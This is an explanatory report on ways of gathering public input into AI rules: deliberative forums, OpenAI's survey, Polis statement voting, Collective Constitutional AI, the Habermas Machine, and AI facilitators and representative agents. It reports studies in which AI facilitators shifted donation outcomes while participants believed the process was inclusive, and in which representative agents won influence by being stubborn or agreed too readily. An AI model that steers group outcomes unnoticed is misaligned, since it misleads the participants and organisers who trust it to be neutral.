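To protect the discussion, the organisers have an advisory committee check the briefing materials, and participants question outside experts and talk on a platform that Stanford runs. For the Industry-Wide Forum, reviewers came from civil society organisations and from universities in India and the United States, and some also answered participants' questions. Stanford then publishes the results, whether or not they suit the company. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, presents publication as a way for other companies, researchers and governments to benefit too.

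These measures make it difficult for a company to plant a false claim or bury an awkward finding, but they may not ensure balance in every respect. Chang and colleagues describe panels of "competing experts", but Meta describes the same stage of its forums as a session with "industry experts". If most panellists work in the industry, they may disagree about details and still share assumptions that a consumer advocate would question.

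After the wearables forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, while more than 90% agreed that it gave everyone an opportunity to take part. The 20% figure is hard to interpret, because the software is supposed to raise arguments that a group has neglected, and a participant might experience that as pressure. It is still high enough that the lab should ask those people what they noticed.

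Another weakness is that the same people design the method, run the event and evaluate it. Fishkin and Siu contributed to the 2023 report, as did developers of the platform. To their credit, they published figures that let readers find problems such as the mismatched German groups. An independent evaluator could also examine decisions that the figures don't show, such as which proposals the organisers considered and dropped.

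### What companies have done with the answers

Meta promises to publish updates on how its forums affect its decisions. The only specific change it names is "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. It came from the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, which took place before the forums on AI. Mute assist was still the only example when Meta updated its page about the forums in June 2026 to include the one on wearables.

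Meta's other accounts are more general. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) writes that the findings of that year's forum informed its approach to user controls and personalised experiences with agents. It lists the findings but does not name a feature that it added, changed or dropped. In the following year's report, Meta (2026) includes the forums among the consultations that informed its work on AI.

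A company can also welcome findings that match what it was already doing. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the Industry-Wide Forum underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she described as key areas for Cohere. Her response may well be sincere, but the public's influence is easiest to see when participants ask for something the company would not otherwise have done.

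The 2023 forum produced at least one recommendation that could serve as such a test. In every country, more than 70% of participants ended in favour of training chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and avoid romance. Some companies earn money from romantic chatbots, so following this advice would cost them money. German support fell slightly during the forum, from 8.23 to 7.94, but remained among the highest for any proposal. Meta's overview of its forums does not mention whether the company accepted this recommendation or why.

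The thin record could have innocent explanations. Meta points out that the forums address long-term questions and may influence many decisions over several years. Product teams also weigh public opinion alongside law, cost and technical limits, so even an influential forum might not lead to any single change that the company could attribute to it. But this makes the claim of influence almost impossible to check, and participants who gave up a weekend have to rely mostly on the company's word.

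A company can take the reasons of a forum's members seriously without having to obey the forum. It could publish each main recommendation, say whether it accepted it, and explain any rejection. OpenAI did something close to this after its own survey, although the people it surveyed had not deliberated. Legislators could also use a forum's conclusions to write a rule, which companies would have to follow whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. In December 2025 the Stanford lab held a symposium with the Hoover Institution and Pepperdine University on public attitudes to AI, and two of the fifty people who attended were members of Congress.

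## Public input without discussion: surveys and voting on statements

A developer can avoid the pressures of group discussion by asking people separately, either through a survey or by having them vote on statements. Neither method needs facilitators, experts or a time when everyone is free, so the developer can reach more people for the same money.

### Why separate answers can be better

When people judge a question independently, some of their errors cancel out, so the average of a high guess and a low one may be more accurate than either. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. When some students could see the others' estimates and revise their own, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

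How freely an AI agent should spend money is not a factual question, but independent answers still help an organiser who wants to know what the public thinks. People who talk in the same small group tend to end up with somewhat similar answers, so each extra member adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between two group members' answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a forum of 500 people measures average opinion about as precisely as a survey of 263 people who answered alone.

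People who answer alone are still not independent of everything, since they may all have picked up the same mistake from the news.

The main drawback is that respondents learn little from one another. Suppose a woman answers that an AI should "always ask" for approval because she has never heard that people who get constant prompts start approving them out of habit. Someone in a discussion forum might have told her. A developer that surveys ten thousand more people who haven't heard the argument will only measure the same uninformed opinion more precisely.

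In the experiment on immigration by Minozzi and colleagues, people who worked through the arguments alone gained more than half as much as those who also discussed them. A developer might therefore get a good part of the benefit of a forum from a survey that gives people a balanced briefing and time to think.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

The largest AI developers have mostly used simpler surveys. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August it published a fuller study. The fuller study recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

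Participants never read the Model Spec. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts from an imaginary user on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about how a model should answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own.

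To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random choice would score 50%. OpenAI also concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so they may have matched participants' rankings partly because of that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributed.

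OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes. In the first, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher proposed changes after reading participants' answers, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would value a response that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

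Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the study, describes three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. The ban on exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them stayed in place.
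- **Declined:** many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- **Deferred:** a large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but needed more research and safeguards.

The adopted change made an existing policy clearer, while the other two would have allowed models to do more. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about both. Someone comparing four replies to one prompt is not prompted to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million personalised messages. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But on the most contested subjects, the company had therefore asked for opinions in a form it did not think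 sufficient for a decision. In a forum, participants could have considered those risks and said whether they still wanted the changes.

The survey had little influence on later events. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised campaign messages even if a human reviews them before sending. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from employees, advisers and investors.

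### What OpenAI did next

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset of the criteria that participants had written and rated, for other researchers to use. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants scored each criterion from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Criteria are more useful to a developer than rankings alone, because two people may prefer the same response for different reasons.

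The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences among new responses. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries, and used 140 of the prompts. When one response scored higher on the criteria than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, matching about 75% of its pairwise comparisons. This makes sense, because no single score can match the preferences of everyone in a group that disagrees.

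The study shows that an organiser can collect reasons without holding a discussion. But participants did not see the criteria others had added, so one person's good reason could not change anyone else's mind.

OpenAI recruited new people for this study only to test its scoring method, and did not ask them to propose changes to the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it reported no new round of the survey. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

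### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has consulted people more regularly, completing seven Global Dialogues by early 2026. Each is a survey of about a thousand people. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, participants join through Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. They then spend between 15 minutes and an hour on Remesh, where they answer questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers. The organisation calls this deliberation, although participants do not have a conversation.

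The Collective Intelligence Project designed the sixth round, on AI agents, with the Industry-Wide Forum that Meta helped to run. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it says it wanted to know how far people trust agents and what they would give up for more control. The question about permission posed such a trade-off, and most people accepted slower agents.

The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that, in the same round, 94% of people who use AI daily for work wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for financial errors were very important, and most held the companies that build agents primarily responsible. These answers are harder to act on because the reported findings don't include the cost of human intervention or refunds, and users might feel differently if they had to pay for them.

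It is also uncertain whose views these are. In reply to a reader, the Collective Intelligence Project described the participants as a "stratified representative sample" from around 70 countries. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) instead describes the recruitment as purposive, even though Hadfield works for the organisation. Purposive recruitment means that the organisers chose whom to include rather than drawing people at random. The paper also measures how closely each sample matches the world's population.

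Their index adds up the absolute differences between each category's share of the sample and its share of the population, halves the total and subtracts it from 1. Suppose half of a population lives in cities but 80% of the sample does. The city and non-city shares each differ by 0.3, so the index is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.7. For a perfect match, 30% of the sample would have to be replaced with people who live outside cities.

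The round on agents scored 0.995 for gender and 0.80 for continent, but only 0.34 when Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together. A sample of 1,000 is too small to fill all those categories, but an ideal sample of that size could still score about 0.79. Large national and regional surveys also do badly by this standard because they cover too few countries.

Weighting can correct part of the mismatch, but it makes the results less precise. In the example with too many city dwellers, each rural answer would count four times as much as each urban one, and a sample of 1,000 would be only as precise as a well-matched sample of 640. Weighting cannot supply the views of a group in which nobody took part. It also cannot correct for everyone who joined being willing to do online studies, which may be why a majority said they used AI every day.

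### How Polis finds agreement between groups

In an ordinary survey the organiser writes the options, but in statement voting the participants write them, so they can raise issues the organiser has overlooked. The best-known system is Polis, which Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren developed in Seattle in the early 2010s. Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis in 2015 to help decide how to regulate Uber.

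Participants can vote to agree, disagree or pass on a statement, and can submit new statements, but they cannot reply to one. Someone who objects to "Agents should always ask before spending" has to write a separate statement for others to vote on, such as "Agents should ask only above a limit". This prevents a quarrel between two people from taking over the page, but it also means the objector can't ask the original statement's author for a reason.

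Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement:

| | Always ask | Ask above a limit | Refund all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | not seen |
| Dana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eve | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Here 1 means "agree", −1 means "disagree" and 0 means "pass". In a real consultation most cells are empty, because nobody votes on hundreds of statements. The software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote, then places people on a map so that those who voted alike are close together. It then divides them into a few groups by their position on the map. Ana and Ben would form one group and Dana and Eve another, even though nobody asked about their age, party or country.

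The software can then look for statements with support in every group. To estimate how likely a member of a group is to agree with a statement, it adds one to the group's number of agreements and two to its number of votes, then divides the first total by the second. The additions prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member has voted and she agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. The software multiplies the estimates for all the groups together to get a score called group-informed consensus.

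Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and Polis divides them into a group of 90 and a group of 10. Statement A is "Agents may spend up to $50 without asking." Statement B is "Agents may spend up to $50 without asking if the company refunds mistakes."

| | Large group | Small group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 of 90 agree: 81/92 = 0.88 | 2 of 10 agree: 3/12 = 0.25 | 82% | 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22 |
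| Statement B | 60 of 90 agree: 61/92 = 0.66 | 7 of 10 agree: 8/12 = 0.67 | 67% | 0.66 × 0.67 = 0.44 |

By simple majority, A wins easily. By group-informed consensus, B scores twice as high, because most people in both groups accept it.

Whether B should win depends on who the ten people are. A developer has good reason not to let the other 90 outvote them if they have lost money to fraud, but less reason to give them so much influence if they work for a payments company. The formula treats both cases alike. The formula's ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 100 people in one group, A would have scored 0.81 and B 0.67, and the ranking would have followed the majority again.

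A high score shows that people in different groups agree with a statement, but they may all lack the same information. Organisers can reduce this problem by briefing people before they vote. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process on Remesh in which participants first learned about an issue, then exchanged views in a structured text format. The organisers also used a form of bridging-based ranking, which, like group-informed consensus, favours statements that people accept across their usual divisions.

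### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for an AI model and then trained a model on those rules. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. They differed on whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers left out both statements because neither had enough support across the groups.

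The researchers turned the remaining popular statements into a "public constitution" by merging similar ones and rewording them as instructions for training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models by the same method, one on each constitution. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues published the comparison in 2024. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. When asked about contentious subjects, it tended to recast the question in positive terms rather than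 refuse.

The experiment showed that a developer can turn public votes into training rules without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the votes caused every difference between the models, because the researchers made many choices in removing, combining and rewriting statements. It also provides little evidence about considered opinion, since participants received no balanced briefing and had no discussion.

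When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. It described feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the much longer constitution of January 2026, but did not mention a new public vote.

### How open input can amplify division

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project all recruited their participants. Letting anybody join could cost a developer less, but the results might make the public look more divided than it is or give people more to argue about.

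The first danger is self-selection. Suppose 800 of a developer's 1,000 users have moderate views on agents, 100 want agents banned, and 100 want them free of all restrictions. If 5% of the moderates and half of the others respond to an open invitation, the developer will hear from 40 moderates and 100 people at the extremes. Extreme views will then make up 71% of responses, though only 20% of users hold them and nobody has changed their mind.

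Product reviews can overrepresent people with strong opinions. Nan Hu and colleagues reported in 2009 that customer ratings on Amazon clustered at the top and bottom of the scale. When the researchers asked everyone in a group to rate the same music album, most ratings fell in between. A developer can avoid much of this distortion by inviting a random sample and following up with those who don't reply. If it also wants an open consultation, it can publish the volunteers' answers separately and use them to find new arguments instead of counting support.

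Organised campaigns can do more damage, because one person can pose as thousands. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, and a single college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million. Staff could once spot many such comments by their repeated wording, but a language model can now phrase each one differently.

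Group-informed consensus makes it easier for a campaign to win. In the earlier example, suppose supporters of statement A create 20 accounts that copy the small group's votes on every other subject, so that Polis places them in that group. If all 20 agree with A and disagree with B, the small group's estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.72 for A and falls from 0.67 to 0.25 for B. The scores become 0.63 for A and 0.17 for B, which reverses the result. To prevent this, an organiser can give each invited person a single-use link and check for accounts with suspiciously similar votes. Stricter identity checks would keep out more false accounts, but they might also deter people who would only speak anonymously.

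Even honest participants influence one another if they can see the score. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news site an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with an artificial upvote than an untouched one, and the final ratings of the artificially upvoted comments were 25% higher on average. This effect appeared in discussions of politics but not of every subject. Readers largely corrected the artificial downvotes.

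On a page about AI agents, an early lead could therefore make a slight preference look like a large majority, and the losing side might wrongly conclude that almost everyone opposed it. Organisers can prevent this by showing statements in random order and hiding the totals until a person has voted. Polis asks people to vote on a statement before they see its results, but organisers can display the map of opinion groups while voting is open. Keeping the map hidden until the end would stop people from voting with the group they want to belong to.

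Ranking by consensus creates a different problem, because vague statements tend to win. Suppose someone adds "An agent should protect its user's money" to the earlier vote, and 88 of the large group and nine of the small group agree. It scores 0.81, far above both specific proposals, but a developer cannot tell from it when an agent should ask. The groups disagree again when staff have to decide what "protect" means, and each may accuse staff of ignoring the vote.

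One prompt in OpenAI's dataset asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. The criteria that participants rated positively included both leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and adding relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues excluded both from their short list of compatible criteria but kept a call for a neutral, culturally sensitive tone, which does not settle whether a response should mention religion. They acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and published the full set of criteria so that others can see the conflicts.

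An organiser can discourage vague statements by asking for ones that include a trade-off, as the Collective Intelligence Project did when it asked about permission and speed together. The organiser can also hold a second vote on questions that popular statements leave open. For example, if participants supported "An agent should protect its user's money", they could then choose between a prompt for every purchase, a $50 limit, and a higher price that pays for refunds.

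## AI systems as mediators and representatives in deliberation

A million people can vote on statements about AI agents without having to respond to anyone else's reasons. This reflects what Fishkin calls a trilemma, in which organisers want equal influence, mass participation and thoughtful discussion but usually get only two. A vote leaves out discussion, an open forum lets the most active participants dominate, and a deliberative poll has rarely had room for more than a few thousand people.

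The rule-based software on Stanford's platform can run a speaking queue and an agenda in many rooms at once, but somebody still has to combine what people say in them. A language model could do this, because it reads and writes ordinary text. It could also suggest arguments, question people about their views or speak in their place. In any of these roles it might bias the result, even if nobody intended it to.

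### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and others, mostly at Google DeepMind, published the Habermas Machine in 2024. They tested it in groups of up to five, which spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32 of them.
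3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how he or she would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election. Participants see the leading candidates and rank them themselves.
5. Participants criticise the winner. The system drafts revised statements in response, and the participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

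Suppose five people are discussing AI agents, and the second model predicts these rankings of three drafts:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Free up to a limit | Limit plus refunds | Always ask |
| Ben | Free up to a limit | Limit plus refunds | Always ask |
| Chloe | Limit plus refunds | Free up to a limit | Always ask |
| Dana | Always ask | Limit plus refunds | Free up to a limit |
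| Eve | Always ask | Limit plus refunds | Free up to a limit |

Only Chloe puts "limit plus refunds" first, but it wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three to two. If the model misread Chloe's paragraph and swapped her first two choices, "free up to a limit" would win instead. In a 2026 reassessment of the system, Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Participants can correct some errors when they rank the drafts themselves, but not if an error prevented a draft from being shown to them.

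In the 2024 experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators. The system took seconds to write a statement, while the people took several minutes. Approval rose further after the round of critiques. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many participants held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements.

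Groups were also less divided afterwards. In a representative British sample, opinions in different groups shifted in the same direction on some topics. Convergence alone does not show that opinions improved, and the researchers deliberately included no check on the substance of what people wrote. If all five participants believed that banks always refund fraudulent purchases, the winning statement might well rest on that mistake.

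### Agreement on a text and agreement through reasons

The Habermas Machine has less in common with Habermas's theory than its name suggests. In his account of discourse, people agree because they have heard one another's reasons and found them convincing, but users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Dana could accept "limit plus refunds" without finding out why Ana thinks constant prompts are useless, and Ana would not have to answer Dana's worry about hidden instructions. Tessler and colleagues define "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. Such acceptance is a useful starting point for a negotiation, but Habermas would not have treated it as a justification.

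The system also chooses drafts by predicted approval. A draft may score well because it addresses everyone's concerns or because it is too vague to offend anyone, and statement voting has the same weakness. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups but warn that a larger group might get short, bland ones.

Keeping participants apart stops them from interrupting or outtalking each other and lets them give unpopular opinions without facing the others. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they had little chance to build trust, and Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people need that trust to stand by an agreement later. The system also treats every paragraph as sincere, so an employee of a payments company who learned how it works could misstate her opinion to move the draft toward what she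 wants.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that generates a new statement. They favour the first because the second may replace human deliberation. But selecting and summarising statements also involve choices. Enríquez and colleagues note that researchers have found that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. A person can object to a generated draft she receives, but she may never learn that a summary left out her view.

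Tessler and colleagues propose including large numbers of people by working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Each resident could compare her table's statement with those for her cluster and the whole group, which is easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions.

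However, the seating could determine whose concerns are kept. Suppose 200 of the residents care for elderly relatives and worry about fraud, and a table's statement leaves out any concern that fewer than three members raise. If two carers sit at each table, their concern disappears from all 100 statements, whereas if they sit together, everyone at 20 tables raises it. The system gave minorities extra weight after critiques, which might prevent this, but that result comes from groups of five or fewer and a single layer. Tessler and colleagues say researchers still need to test the layered version in real settings.

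### Steering that a measure of agreement misses

A model can also join a live conversation as a facilitator. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* with 879 people, who helped divide $7,200 among nine real charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time in a five-minute text chat, and each person then proposed a split. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the donations. In the first study, 204 people tried three models as facilitators. In the second, 675 people each had one discussion with a model that summarised, one with a model that looked for common failures such as premature agreement, and one with no facilitator.

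The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred to have one, citing inclusiveness as the main reason. Yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal, and people wrote slightly less to one another when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

The facilitators also shifted the share of money going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. A measure of agreement would not detect this. For example, three people might give a charity 40%, 50% and 60% after talking among themselves, but 45%, 55% and 65% after talking with a model. They disagree equally in both cases, but the charity's share is five percentage points higher in the second.

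This finding is less secure than the others because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and some differences among nine charities would arise by chance. They also had no human facilitators for comparison, and people can steer a group too. But human biases partly cancel out across many rooms. If 100 facilitators each push their rooms by about five points in random directions, the average push will typically be about half a point (5/√100), whereas one model that pushes every room five points in the same direction produces an average push of five points however many rooms there are.

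Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators had influenced the outcome. An organiser therefore could not rule out steering by asking participants whether the facilitator seemed fair.

A model has less freedom to steer a discussion if people write its material in advance. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot for discussions of AI in healthcare. They compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society. Two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute text chat, a language model compared the conversation with the list. The bot then picked a missing argument at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered", without asking anyone to reply.

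In the first of two experiments, with 1,786 people, groups mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator. The difference between the two moderator labels was not statistically significant. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect only in the first experiment.

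Such a bot could supply the opposing arguments that Ana, Ben and Chloe lacked, but it did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people whose group included the bot mostly rated the discussion as less representative, even though it was broader. Parisi and colleagues' participants felt more included although little had changed, so participants' feelings are not a good guide to what happened in either study.

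Vuk and colleagues measured the range of arguments but not whether anyone's opinion was better considered. Whoever writes the list of arguments can still favour one side, but outsiders can count the arguments on each side, which they cannot do with a model's unwritten tendencies.

### Preparing people to talk to one another

A model might influence the outcome even less if people used it only before the discussion began. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment in which 1,173 Americans read a short neutral text on one of three policies, such as the use of live facial recognition by police. For the next seven minutes, some chatted with a language model that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated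 video. The model was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. All the participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

Groups that had prepared with the model scored higher on an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of them did better than the median video group, where 50% would mean no effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the score, but before the discussion started it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The model improved scores in groups with members on both sides but made no difference in one-sided groups, perhaps because questions cannot bring in arguments that nobody in the room knows.

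*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* also contains the best evidence here that a model can help people without steering their opinions. Opinions moved by similar amounts from start to finish, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale among people who used the model, 0.76 among those who wrote alone and 0.79 among those who watched the video. The direction of change did not differ either. People who used the model reconsidered more before the discussion, when 30% of them changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video.

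One weakness is that the researchers used the same language model to ask the questions and to score the discussions. They checked its scores against another model and human ratings of 108 messages and found them consistent. Even so, participants who had just practised with the model may have picked up a style that it rates highly.

The model also slightly increased empathy with opponents, but most of this advantage had gone by the end of the discussion. Such effects tend to be short-lived. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the June 2026 experiment with partisan chatbots, had 1,983 participants. Compared with participants whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them, affective polarisation was 11% lower among those whose chatbot came from the other party and agreed, and about 7% lower among those whose chatbot came from their own party and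 disagreed. The 7% difference was mostly because participants felt less warmly towards their own side. Participants' positions on the issues did not shift in any condition.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked with a dissenting chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying than the predictable ones.

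Another problem with using such a chatbot to reduce hostility is that a Democrat may warm to Republicans because a chatbot playing a Republican agreed with her, even though no actual Republican has done so. The researchers present the chatbot as a way to study why contact between opponents works, not as a replacement for that contact.

### Agents that speak for people

If an AI system only prepares people to talk, they still have to find time for the conversation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested an alternative in which an AI agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other people's agents. They suggest that such agents could represent people in many more discussions than those people could attend, including technical ones and ones involving a company's confidential information.

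In their main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each with a different topic:

- **Speaking for oneself:** the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
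- **Being represented:** an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion in her place.
- **Input to a single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and decided the budget without any discussion.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, being represented 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated speaking for themselves and being represented as about equally fair. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

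Anthis and colleagues calculate that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, which matches their satisfaction questionnaire. The same calculation gives 58% for participants' direct comparisons of the three processes and 40% for the ratings they gave during each process.

The experiment also provides little evidence on how representation compares with human deliberation, because no participant talked to another person. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, about half preferred the discussion and half preferred an agent. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 points after being represented. Some of that change would probably have occurred even if they had just answered twice.

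In a separate set of 5,947 discussions, all the participants were agents representing invented people, and the researchers randomly varied the instructions those people gave. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched its person's preferred one. They added up the differences between the two budgets across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. For example, if a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the match is 100 − 40/2 = 80.

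Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. They also gained influence by stating exact figures and by speaking later in each round. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on personal stories or structured logic made no significant difference.

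The last result would partly reassure Sanders, who feared that groups reward a calm and logical style. The other results conflict with Habermas's condition that only the better reasons should decide. People who knew to make their agents wordy and stubborn would win until everyone learned to do the same, and then the advantage would cancel out and the discussions would get worse. In the experiment with human participants, those whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, and many people might therefore choose that setting. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

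An organiser could reduce these differences by giving everyone the same model, limiting message length and randomising the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a fixed number of turns for each agent, but have not tested it.

Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the invented people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers introduced the budgets to force a real conflict. Agreement among agents on a general statement is therefore weak evidence that the people they represent agree.

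Representation also removes the person from the part of the process that was supposed to improve her opinion. If her agent argues for "always ask", she does not have to answer the point about habit herself. She can read the discussion afterwards, but if it involved confidential information, she could neither read it nor check whether her agent had represented her well.

### Simulated citizens and a real poll

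Asking language models to play a representative sample of people, without consulting any real people, would be cheaper still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers drew the panel from respondents to the first survey, and later released the answers to that survey.

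For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 agents. Each agent had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent, and the set matched the panel's initial mix of opinions. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side:

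| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Lowest of the six models | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Highest of the six models | 89.0% | 63.3% | 49.1% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but the simulated panel ended with a majority for halting it with all six models. This happened even though every model could identify the real outcome when the researchers asked directly.

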